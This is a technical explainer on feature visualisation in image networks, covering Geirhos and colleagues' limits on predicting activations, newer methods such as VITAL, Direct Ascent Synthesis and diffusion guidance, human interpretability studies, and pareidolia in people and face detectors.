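Their second argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on GoogLeNet. A visualisation shows roughly where a unit's activation is highest, and knowing where a function is highest gives little information about its values elsewhere.

Suppose that a picture fades gradually from plain grey, at $x = 0$, to a finished visualisation, at $x = 1$. Two units respond to it as follows:

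| $x$ | First unit, $x^{10}$ | Second unit, $1 - (1 - x)^{10}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.9999999999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit hardly responds until the pattern is nearly complete, while the second responds strongly to a faint trace of it. Both activate least at $x = 0$ and most at $x = 1$, so their visualisations are identical. Anyone who has only the visualisation must guess the same activation for both units at $x = 0.5$. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.499 for each unit, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

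The theorem generalises this example. Geirhos and colleagues generously assume that a visualisation gives the exact pictures with the highest and lowest activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, along with those two values. A person then uses any rule $D$ to predict the activation for every other picture. Guessing halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ every time is never wrong by more than half the range. No rule can guarantee anything better, because for every unit $f$ there is another unit $f'$ with the same visualisation and

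$$\max_x \, \lvert f'(x) - D(x) \rvert \geq \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof constructs two units like those in the table. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme pictures and then climbs to its maximum. The other climbs in the first half and then stays at its maximum. With a single input that runs from 0 to 1, they could be

$$\max(0, \, 2x - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - \max(0, \, 1 - 2x)$$

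At $x = 0.5$ the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any single guess must be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Both formulas use only ReLU and simple arithmetic, so a small network can compute them exactly. (Their flat stretches mean that many pictures tie for the highest or lowest activation. The two units in the table have no ties and still differ by almost the whole range.)

### When prediction is possible

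Knowing more about the unit could rule out some of the alternatives. Geirhos and colleagues worked out whether various kinds of extra knowledge would guarantee a useful prediction:

| What one knows about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one predict whether it is closer to the highest or lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
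| It is piecewise linear | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards, like $x^{10}$) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate $L$ | No | Only if $L$ is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

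"No" means that no rule works for every unit of that kind, though a rule can work for particular units. Convexity helps a little by excluding the second unit in the earlier table, but the largest error can still be at least a quarter of the range.

It may seem surprising that weighted sums fail. Consider two units that each look at two pixels, with values between 0 and 1:

$$f_1 = 0.9 x_1 + 0.1 (1 - x_2), \qquad f_2 = 0.1 x_1 + 0.9 (1 - x_2)$$

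Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ are lowest when the first pixel is black and the second is white, and highest when it's the other way round. But if both pixels are white, $f_1$ is 0.9 and $f_2$ is 0.1. The picture that gives the highest value shows which pixels should be bright, but not how much each one matters.

Regularisation can help in this case. With a penalty on squared pixel values, as in Simonyan's method for class pictures, the best picture for a weighted sum is proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that such a penalty could make prediction reliable. So a constraint that makes pictures easier to look at can sometimes also make them more informative.

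The limit on the rate of change is the most interesting row for real networks because it requires similar pictures to get similar activations. Suppose a unit goes from 0 to 1 between two pictures a distance of 1 apart. If $L$ is 1, the activation has to rise in a straight line between them. If $L$ is 2 or more, there's no guarantee. Some of GoogLeNet's units change very quickly. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

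### A worst case, and how likely it is

The theorem shows that misleading alternatives exist, but not that training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that ordinary training could easily learn, but they leave open how often it does. They also show that someone who controls a network can alter it to make its visualisations misleading.

The standard is also extremely demanding. The theorem extends to the photographs that activate a unit most, so it isn't specifically an argument against artificial pictures. Without some assumption about how a network behaves on untested pictures, its responses to a million photographs wouldn't determine its response to the next one. We usually assume that a well-tested network will treat similar photographs similarly, which is often reasonable.

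Visualisations help people predict activations in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), people who saw them could pick the more strongly activating of two photographs 82% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows a person to be right about a particular unit, though the visualisation alone can't show whether they are right.

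Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether simpler units are easier to interpret, as their theory suggests. They started the search from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction in the first steps. Across 84 GoogLeNet units, those with sharper turns tended to have lower interpretability scores from an earlier experiment (rank correlation −0.36). But the straightness of the whole path had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). These results are at most a hint that the theory matters for trained networks.

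### Using a visualisation as a hypothesis

Defenders of feature visualisation usually argue that it suggests what a unit responds to, and that photographs can then test the suggestion. *Feature Visualization* used photographs this way to check that channel 143 responds to fur. The article acknowledges that optimisation generally gives only one extreme example, whereas a collection of photographs covers the whole range of activations.

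The same article argues that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. This is partly right. If adding fur to a picture raises the channel's activation, fur is a cause of the response in that picture. But something else might cause most of the channel's responses to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs. The two sides therefore disagree less than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests, and mainly about how much a visualisation proves on its own.

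An optimised picture can produce a far stronger response than any ordinary picture, so it may not show how a model typically responds. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. The optimised picture drove the model's version of a face-responsive brain area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did, though the comparison used only one photograph. The paper warns that the model isn't necessarily treating the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

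Cammarata and colleagues tested whether such extreme pictures represent a unit's ordinary behaviour, using channel 379 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed3b. Its visualisations always showed curves at a particular angle, even when the search rewarded variety. The channel was active for only 11% of the image patches in the dataset. The patches with the strongest activations contained similar curves, those with weak activations contained flatter or tilted ones, and those with activations near zero mostly contained straight lines.

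Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by how strongly the channel responded. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for an estimated 55% of the channel's total activation across the dataset. Many of the other patches that activated it contained subtle curves he had missed.

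Photographs alone could have misled the researchers, because many of those that activated the channel most strongly showed clocks. They therefore drew artificial curves and varied the angle, curvature and colour. A simple drawn curve could raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset, with no clock in the picture. Drawn angles also activated the channel, but less strongly than curves, and the response grew as the researchers made the corner rounder.

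In this case, the visualisation suggested the right hypothesis. The result also limits what we can learn about hidden channels from the earlier check. Visualisations of whole classes scored near 0 in the part of GoogLeNet that includes layer mixed3b, but a visualisation of one of that layer's own channels was accurate. Curves are unusually easy to test, though, because anyone can draw them and change one property at a time. Doing the same for fur or dogs' heads would be much harder.

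### Repeats and newer methods

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the layer-by-layer comparison with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation and again found that conventional visualisations did badly. It also introduced a method that starts from a photograph $x_0$ and maximises

$$f(x) - \lambda \, \lVert h(x) - h(x_0) \rVert$$

where $f$ is the activation to raise and $h$ gives the activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the new picture close to the photograph, as the network represents it. (The method also applies the same random transformations to both pictures.) On average, the results were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to one another.

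That doesn't make them more natural than photographs. Suppose each photograph's activations consist of a pattern common to the class plus an equal amount of unrelated individual variation. Two photographs would then have a correlation of 0.5, but a picture with only the common pattern would have a correlation of about 0.71 with each photograph. Exaggerating a class may produce something like that pattern. Starting from a photograph and penalising changes also makes it easier to get a good score.

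A picture can pass this test without showing what was in the original photograph. When *Feature Accentuation* raised the logit for "school bus" on a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although the photograph had strongly suppressed that logit. The method therefore adds a map of which parts of the original contributed to the response, and hides changes to the other parts. The result can suggest why the network made a mistake. The network labelled one photograph of a barber shop as a truck, and it seemed to have responded to a wrinkled curtain as if it were a truck's side. Covering the curtain and running the network again would test this.

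Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, didn't repeat the check, but they provide related evidence from newer networks. They made class pictures with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* and with their own method, and measured how often each network gave the pictures the intended label:

| Network | Fourier method | VITAL |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% | 99.9% |
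| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 100.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 25.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 17.0% | 89.6% |

A picture made to raise one logit usually gets a different label. The search ignores the other logits, so patterns that raise the chosen one can raise another even more. Görgün and colleagues also mapped the activations just before the logits for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the Fourier pictures all fell at one point away from them. The map is two-dimensional and can distort distances, but it suggests that the late rise in similarity in GoogLeNet may not occur in every network.

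VITAL changes a picture until its activations match those of photographs of a class, rather than maximising an activation. It sorts each channel's activations by size before comparing them. Sorting discards their positions, so an eye can be anywhere in the picture. But fifty eyes would produce far too many strong activations, so the method discourages the repeated patterns common in older visualisations.

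The method's pictures landed in the middle of the correct clusters, but partly because it copies the statistics of real photographs. If photographs of hummingbirds often include feeders, a feeder may appear in the picture whether or not the network uses it. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the unit's response, so that grass behind an animal counts for less. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly warns that the hand-designed constraints in older methods may introduce biases from outside the network.

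One could also adapt the layer-by-layer check to hidden channels. For channel 143, this would mean comparing its visualisations with photographs with and without fur, using only the layers before mixed4a. This choice of photographs would make sense only if the channel detects fur, so one would first need to test that separately, much as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves.

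## Natural-looking images from CLIP and other recent methods

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, used a form of activation maximisation to make natural-looking images from ordinary CLIP models, which learned only to match images with text. The images show scenes such as a volcano erupting in Iceland or Cambridge on a winter night, with none of DeepDream's stray eyes and swirling fur. Plain optimisation on the same kind of network produces noise, so much of how these images look must depend on the optimisation method.

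### A picture built at many sizes

The method raises the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for a description. It doesn't use a softmax, so making other descriptions fit worse doesn't by itself improve the result.

Instead of adjusting pixels directly, it adds up components $P_r$ of $r$ by $r$ pixels. They range from a single pixel to 224 by 224, and the method enlarges each one to full size:

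$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \tanh\left( \sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \right)$$

The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, which keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). The search changes all the components at once.

A row of four pixels shows why this helps. Suppose that it has components of one, two and four pixels, and that the gradient at each pixel is +1 or −1 (ignoring tanh). The one-pixel component adds up all four gradients and changes every pixel by the total. The two-pixel component does the same for each half of the row. A step then changes each pixel by these amounts, up to sign:

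| Gradient | One-pixel component | Two-pixel component | Four-pixel component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| + + − − | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| + − + − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The broadest pattern grows seven times as fast as the finest one, although their gradients are equally strong. This difference in speed, like the Fourier basis in *Feature Visualization*, changes only which images the search reaches first, so stopping after 100 steps, as Fort and Whitaker do, probably affects the result.

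Each step averages the gradients across 32 altered copies of the picture and three CLIP models. Each copy has random noise added and is shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction. To leave room for the shifts, the search uses a 336 by 336 pixel picture and keeps only the middle at the end.

Fort and Whitaker ran an ablation, removing parts of their method to see what each part did. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise. Adding the altered copies and the extra models gave some structure, but a coherent scene appeared only with the components of different sizes. Fort and Whitaker also say that the components aren't enough without the shifts and noise.

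### How much of the picture comes from CLIP

Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation are hidden in all discriminative models". There is some truth to this, since the sum of components contains no information about volcanoes or the Brazilian flag, so what makes those recognisable must come from CLIP. The method can also start from CLIP's vector for a photograph instead of a text. That vector has only 512 numbers, while the photograph has 150,528, but the resulting pictures recover the photograph's main elements, layout and style.

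But a generative model also has to assign higher probability to realistic pictures than to unrealistic ones, and the ablation suggests that CLIP doesn't do this well by itself. Fort and Whitaker acknowledge that both noise and sensible pictures can match a description closely. In terms of Bayes' rule, CLIP supplies something like the fit between picture and text, while the search supplies a crude substitute for $p(x)$, the probability of the picture. Fort and Whitaker also point out that their pictures have the same balance of broad and fine patterns as photographs. This is evidence that the constraint works, but not that CLIP learned the balance, because the constraint itself favours broad patterns.

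The prompts also shape the pictures, because the objective is a weighted sum of similarities to several texts. For one set of pictures, Fort and Whitaker gave "Optical Character Recognition" a weight of −0.3, because CLIP otherwise tends to give higher scores to pictures with the description written in them. They also gave "multiple exposure" a weight of −0.3, and gave a list of rendering terms, including "volumetric lighting", a weight of 0.3.

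Suppose a picture of a volcano has a similarity of 0.30 to "volcano" and 0.10 to the text about character recognition, while a picture containing the written word "volcano" has similarities of 0.33 and 0.25. The picture with the word scores higher on the first similarity alone, but with the negative weight on the second, the picture of the volcano scores higher, at 0.270 to 0.255. The helper prompt therefore hides the fact that CLIP responds to written words.

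"All discriminative models" is also too broad, since Fort and Whitaker report that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing natural-looking images, for no obvious reason. Running the same search on a CLIP with random weights would be a useful control, because it would show what the constraint produces without learned features.

D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, tested the method on 10,000 captions of everyday photographs. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, as seen by another network. Lower is better. They also included the method from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), which optimises pixels while randomly moving the picture, changing its colours and adding noise:

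| Method | FID | Similarity to the caption according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, one CLIP | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| Direct Ascent Synthesis, three CLIPs | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| D’Orazio and colleagues | 72.5 | 38.6 |

Three trained image generators in the same comparison had FIDs between 12.2 and 27.5, so the attractive examples in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* aren't typical of what it does with arbitrary captions. Using three models made a large difference in this comparison, although Fort and Whitaker say it helps only marginally. The 2024 method had by far the highest CLIP similarity but some of the least realistic pictures, so a high score from the network that guided the search is a poor sign of quality.

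D'Orazio and colleagues got better pictures partly by using more information from photographs. Their search starts from a blurred photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, and a further term moves the picture's vector towards those of similar photographs. They describe this as image synthesis "using CLIP alone", which is true only in that they use no trained image generator and leave CLIP's weights unchanged.

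### Networks trained to resist small changes

The other option is to keep the search simple and change the network. Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training picture that misleads the network most, then trains the network to classify the changed picture correctly. This makes the network robust, meaning that small changes to the input have little effect on its output.

A network that just adds up weighted pixels shows how this affects the gradient. Suppose two patterns both indicate a dog. A very faint one brightens 1,000 pixels by 0.01 each, and an easily visible one brightens 30 pixels by 0.2 each. If every weight is 1, the faint pattern adds 10 to the dog score and the visible one adds 6, so an ordinary network would rely more on the faint pattern.

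Suppose an attacker can change every pixel by up to 4/255, or about 0.016. The attacker can remove up to 15.7 from the faint pattern's contribution, leaving −5.7, but only about 0.5 from the visible pattern's, leaving 5.5. A network trained against this attacker does better to ignore the faint pattern. Its gradient consists of its weights, so the gradient now shows only the visible pattern. Real networks are more complicated, but this training also discourages them from relying on faint patterns.

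By 2019, Santurkar and colleagues had found that raising a class score gives a grainy picture with a standard network but one that looks like the class with an adversarially trained network (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019). According to *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022), Santurkar's group used a single robust classifier to generate pictures, fill in missing parts and turn sketches into images.

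Kaur and colleagues found the same property with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its answers for many noisy copies of a picture. So the property doesn't require adversarial training. Its cause was still unclear in 2022, according to *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients*. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute it to robustness against changes that lead away from realistic pictures. If such changes have little effect on a network's score, the changes that do raise it should look realistic.

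Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, applied this to CLIP. One of their training methods minimises

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq 4/255} \lVert \phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x + \delta) \rVert_2^2$$

where $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original image network, $\phi$ is the new one and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the picture $x$. The new network learns to give the altered picture nearly the same vector that the original network gives the unaltered one.

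They then started from noisy grey and searched for a picture whose vector matched a photograph's, without the usual constraints on how the picture should look. Ordinary CLIP produced noise, but the robust version recovered the photograph's subject, colours and structure, and small details such as text, from a vector of only 640 numbers. Different starting points led to much the same picture, sometimes slightly shifted or mirrored. Matching the vector of a description instead produced less realistic but recognisable pictures, including ones of famous paintings and people.

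These pictures show what the retrained network responds to, which isn't necessarily what the original responds to. The original responds to the noise. But the retraining used ImageNet's photographs and no text, so it's unlikely to have taught the network many famous paintings or people. That knowledge probably came from the original CLIP, and the retraining made it easier to extract.

Changing the network can also improve realism more than changing the search. In D'Orazio and colleagues' comparison, a robust CLIP of the same size had an FID of 42.3. Robust versions of CLIP also match human judgments better on which of two pictures is more like a third. For one model, agreement rose from 85.1% to 91.1%. However, robust versions classify ordinary photographs less accurately.

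### VITAL and its reference photographs

VITAL, the 2025 method from Görgün and colleagues that matches a picture to real photographs, keeps the original network. For a class picture, it averages the sorted activations of 50 random photographs of the class, channel by channel. It then minimises the difference between this average and the sorted activations of the new picture:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( z_{(i)} - \bar{z}'_{(i)} \right)^2$$

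Here $z_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest activation in the new picture, $\bar{z}'_{(i)}$ is the average activation of the same rank across the photographs, and $n$ is the number of positions. The full method sums this over channels and several layers, and adds weak penalties on noise.

Suppose a channel for eyes has four positions, and in the photographs the sorted activations are 0, 0, 0 and 8. A picture with one eye matches exactly, so its loss is 0. A picture with four eyes has activations of 8, 8, 8 and 8, and its loss is 48. The second picture scores higher under activation maximisation, because its activations add up to 32 instead of 8.

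This helps to separate the network's contribution to the dreamlike look from the method's. The network responds more strongly in total to four eyes than to one, but researchers don't have to maximise the response, and photographs rarely produce the largest possible one.

VITAL's pictures are also much easier for an outside network to recognise. CLIP gave the intended label to 66.6% of the VITAL pictures made with ResNet-50, compared with 6.7% for the Fourier method and 69.1% for real photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. However, this test measures realism, and much of VITAL's realism comes from its reference photographs.

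An experiment with deliberately bad references makes this clear. Görgün and colleagues contaminated the reference set with photographs from outside the class and tested the resulting pictures on both networks:

| Photographs from outside the class | Intended label from ResNet-50 | Intended label from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.03% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56.20% |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47.30% |

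ResNet-50's weights were the same throughout, so the pictures must have changed because of the references. ResNet-50 still gave the intended label nearly every time, so we can't use its labels to determine whether a picture shows what the network learned or what the references happened to contain.

Weighting activations by their contribution, as VITAL does for hidden units, involves a related trade-off. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted image showed little besides the cap and the colour of its spore print, while the unweighted image showed a whole mushroom with a stem. The unweighted image is easier to recognise, but the weighted one is probably closer to what the network uses.

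### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model brings in even more knowledge from outside the network. It generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many steps, which it has learned to do from a large collection of images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) steers this process with a feature from the network under study. At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished picture. The method calculates how to change the current noisy picture so that the feature responds more strongly to the prediction, then adds a small change in that direction.

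The aim is to draw pictures from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x) \, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of picture $x$ under the diffusion model, $s(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

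The formula also shows what is at stake in choosing a prior, meaning whatever a method assumes about how pictures normally look. Suppose that there are only three kinds of picture:

| Kind of picture | Probability under the prior | Activation | Share at $\beta = 1$ | Share at $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph without the pattern | 0.9 | 0 | 31% | 0.01% |
| Photograph with the pattern | 0.1 | 3 | 69% | 7% |
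| Noise that excites the feature | $10^{-9}$ | 10 | under 0.001% | 93% |

When $\beta = 0$, the feature has no effect and the method produces ordinary photographs. A very large $\beta$ makes the prior irrelevant, so the method produces whatever image activates the feature most, as plain activation maximisation does. Intermediate values produce a photograph with the pattern, but the network doesn't determine which intermediate value to use.

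Older methods also used a prior, but less explicitly. Maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $R$ is a penalty such as total variation, gives the most probable picture under a distribution proportional to $e^{-\lambda R(x)} e^{s(x)}$. The penalty therefore acts as a prior, and total variation gives smooth pictures a higher prior probability.

The stronger the prior, the harder it is to tell whether a pattern in the picture comes from the network or from the prior. Like the image generators in older methods, a diffusion model could turn a response to wings into a picture of a whole bird. The paper acknowledges that its prior may favour plausible pictures and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on. With a weak prior, however, people may not be able to make sense of the picture.

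In one experiment in the paper, the researchers steered the diffusion model with a feature and a text at the same time. Across four pictures, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, while the score for matching the text rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the contents changed greatly. A realistic picture that strongly activates a feature can therefore get most of its contents from something else, such as the text.

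Comparing several generated pictures helps identify the diffusion model's incidental choices, because these should vary from picture to picture. It doesn't help separate things that nearly always occur together in photographs, such as a wing and the rest of the bird. For those, one could remove the rest of the bird from the picture, leave the wing and measure the activation again.

### Do the pictures help people?

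In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), synthetic pictures helped people predict a channel's responses, but real photographs helped more. Judy Borowski, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues showed ten people reference pictures for strong and weak responses of a GoogLeNet channel, then asked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. People chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs as references, 82% with synthetic pictures, and close to 50% with no references. Their correct answers also came 3.7 seconds faster with real photographs than with synthetic pictures.

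In the same set-up, the 23 people in a second experiment answered correctly 72% of the time with synthetic pictures and 91% of the time with photographs. With only one reference picture, the figures were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than other people. Participants did only slightly better on channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones.

Visualisations are usually meant to explain how a network handles photographs, so photographs are a reasonable test, even if they may seem to favour the people who were shown photographs beforehand. A more serious limitation is that the test photographs came from the extremes of each channel's responses, and the response to a typical pair would be harder to predict.

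Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the two-choice test also has a flaw. They repeated a later version of it but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Participants could presumably rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references.

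In the earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, so ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret. The order reverses when the scores are compared with the new baselines, because ResNet-50 gained about 23 points and the transformer about 26. This flaw probably doesn't explain why photographs did better than synthetic pictures in 2020, because they also did better when people saw only strongly activating references.

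Newer synthetic pictures might do better. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to do three things:

1. Rate how well pictures matched a class name, from 1 to 5.
2. Rate how well pictures of a hidden unit matched image patches that activated it strongly.
3. Describe a class picture without knowing its label.

VITAL got the best results in all three. In the third, its descriptions were typically much closer in meaning to the true label than those for MACO. MACO, a 2023 method, gives every wave in the picture the strength it has in a typical image and optimises only the positions of the waves' peaks.

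These ratings don't show that people understood the network better. VITAL's pictures of hidden units copy the statistics of strongly activating patches, so they naturally resemble those patches. A second study, with 42 people, was closer to a test of understanding because participants had to predict how changes to a picture, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. For nine hidden units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. The study didn't compare VITAL with real photographs, so it doesn't show whether the 2020 result still holds.

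In a smaller test of the guided diffusion pictures, four people and two AI models rated sets of four pictures for 100 features, scoring how clearly each set showed a shared idea on a scale from 1 to 4. The people gave the diffusion pictures an average of 2.92 and the MACO pictures 1.92. The raters also gave more similar descriptions of the diffusion pictures. But they could agree on a wrong description, especially if the diffusion model kept adding the same companion object.

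In their main study, Colin and colleagues avoided the two-choice test and compared six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which are large networks trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures and text. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features, and chose those that mattered most to each network's answers on 559 ImageNet photographs.

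For each feature, people saw a MACO picture, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature responded. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described it in words. A click on the strongest point scored 100 and a click on a point of average strength scored 50. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people:

| Network | Median click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
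|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Medium transformer trained on labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The medium transformer trained on labels beat all four foundation models of the same size on both measures. This may be partly because the study used ImageNet photographs, which probably favours networks trained to reproduce human labels. People saw synthetic pictures and photographs together, so we can't tell from the study which helped.

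Colin and colleagues also conclude that how well a network performs is unrelated to how easy it is to interpret. The evidence for this is thin, because with only six networks even a fairly strong relationship could fail to reach statistical significance, and the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and click scores was −0.48. They have better evidence that features confined to a small part of the picture are easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.91.

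People were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though those features had the lowest click score and the least agreement. A clear impression of what a feature means can evidently be wrong, and more natural-looking pictures could make such mistakes more common.

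## Faces in objects and animals in clouds: people and machines compared

People also see things that aren't there, such as a face in an electrical socket or a whale in a cloud. Psychologists call this pareidolia. *Image type reveals evolutionarily shaped perceptual and conceptual mechanisms of pareidolia* (Göbel, Camenzind and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the kind of picture affects pareidolia. Using a tablet and a digital pen, 81 adults each looked at three nature photographs and one picture of white noise, for five minutes each. They were told to "let your imagination run free", draw everything they could see apart from the objects really in the photograph, and say what each drawing was.

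People drew a median of nine things per picture, with a range from 2 to 42, and the number didn't differ significantly between the 16 pictures in the study. Nearly 40% of the drawings were animals. The researchers had GPT-4 sort their 19 categories of drawings into three groups, and the median shares were:

| Group | Nature photographs | White noise |
|---|---|---|
| Natural world, including animals, people and faces | 75.3% | 59.4% |
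| Things people make, such as tools and vehicles | 14.5% | 27.6% |
| Abstract or imaginary things, such as letters and monsters | 10.4% | 11.0% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. Göbel and colleagues suggest that photographs contain curves and outlines that the brain can build into a living thing, while noise contains so few that people rely more on general knowledge. That's plausible, but nature photographs might also make people think of nature. Only four of the 16 pictures were noise, and the reported test statistics match a comparison of 12 pictures with four, so one odd noise picture could greatly affect the results.

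This experiment asked people to find things and gave them five minutes to do it, so it can't show that "our brain never sees nothing", a claim made by Aleksandra Eberhard-Moscicka, one of the researchers, in *Why we see animals everywhere* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2026). People drew humans more often early on and tools more often later, so some of the drawings may be what they came up with after the obvious ones ran out. In earlier experiments, people who were led to expect faces or letters in pure noise reported them in only about a third of the images, according to *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026).

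### A face detector can report nothing

A closed-set classifier doesn't have the option of leaving a picture unlabelled, but a detector does. It scores many candidate boxes in a picture and reports only those that pass a threshold. In the earlier example, softmax turned logits of −6, −8 and −9 into 84% "dog". A detector that converts each score separately, with

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

gives "dog" a probability of 0.25%, and reports nothing. Its training also includes a great many regions where reporting nothing is correct.

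In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) tested how a face detector responds to the illusory faces that people see in objects. They searched a huge collection of web images for phrases like "accidental faces", and one annotator drew boxes around the illusory faces in about 5,000 of the images. They then ran two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector, built on different networks.

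The untouched detector mostly reported nothing. Hamilton and colleagues trained it further on several kinds of pictures and measured its average precision on illusory faces, which is high if the detector finds most of the faces and scores them above its false detections:

| Further training | RetinaFace with MobileNet | RetinaFace with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
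| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Training on animal faces helped far more than blurring, adding noise to or otherwise distorting the human faces. The researchers say animal faces close about half of the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. This holds for the ResNet-50 version, but the figure for MobileNet is only 29%.

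"Seeing Faces in Things" suggests that people may see faces in objects partly because our ancestors had to notice animals as well as other people. Its experiment supports a narrower claim, that a detector trained on more varied faces also responds to more things that resemble faces. The experiment can't show why human vision evolved as it did.

Average precision covers every threshold, so a strict threshold can't be the only reason for the low scores. If the illusory faces had scored a little below the threshold but above everything else, average precision would have been high. The detector's features evidently don't separate a socket with a "face" from other objects very well until it has trained on something other than human faces.

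### Why medium-complexity noise has the most faces

Hamilton and colleagues also offer a simple explanation of why we don't see faces everywhere. Suppose that a face needs four features in four regions: two eyes, a nose and a mouth. In a random picture, each kind of feature turns up in each region at an average rate of $\lambda$. For one region to look right, it must contain exactly one copy of the correct feature, which has a probability of $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$, and none of the three others, which has a probability of $e^{-3\lambda}$. All four regions look right with a probability of

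$$P = \left( \lambda e^{-\lambda} \cdot e^{-3\lambda} \right)^4 = \lambda^4 e^{-16\lambda}$$

A random picture is most likely to contain a face at $\lambda = 0.25$, where about 72 pictures in a million do. At $\lambda = 0.05$, where features are scarce, about 3 in a million do. At $\lambda = 1$, where there are too many stray features, the rate is about 0.1 in a million.

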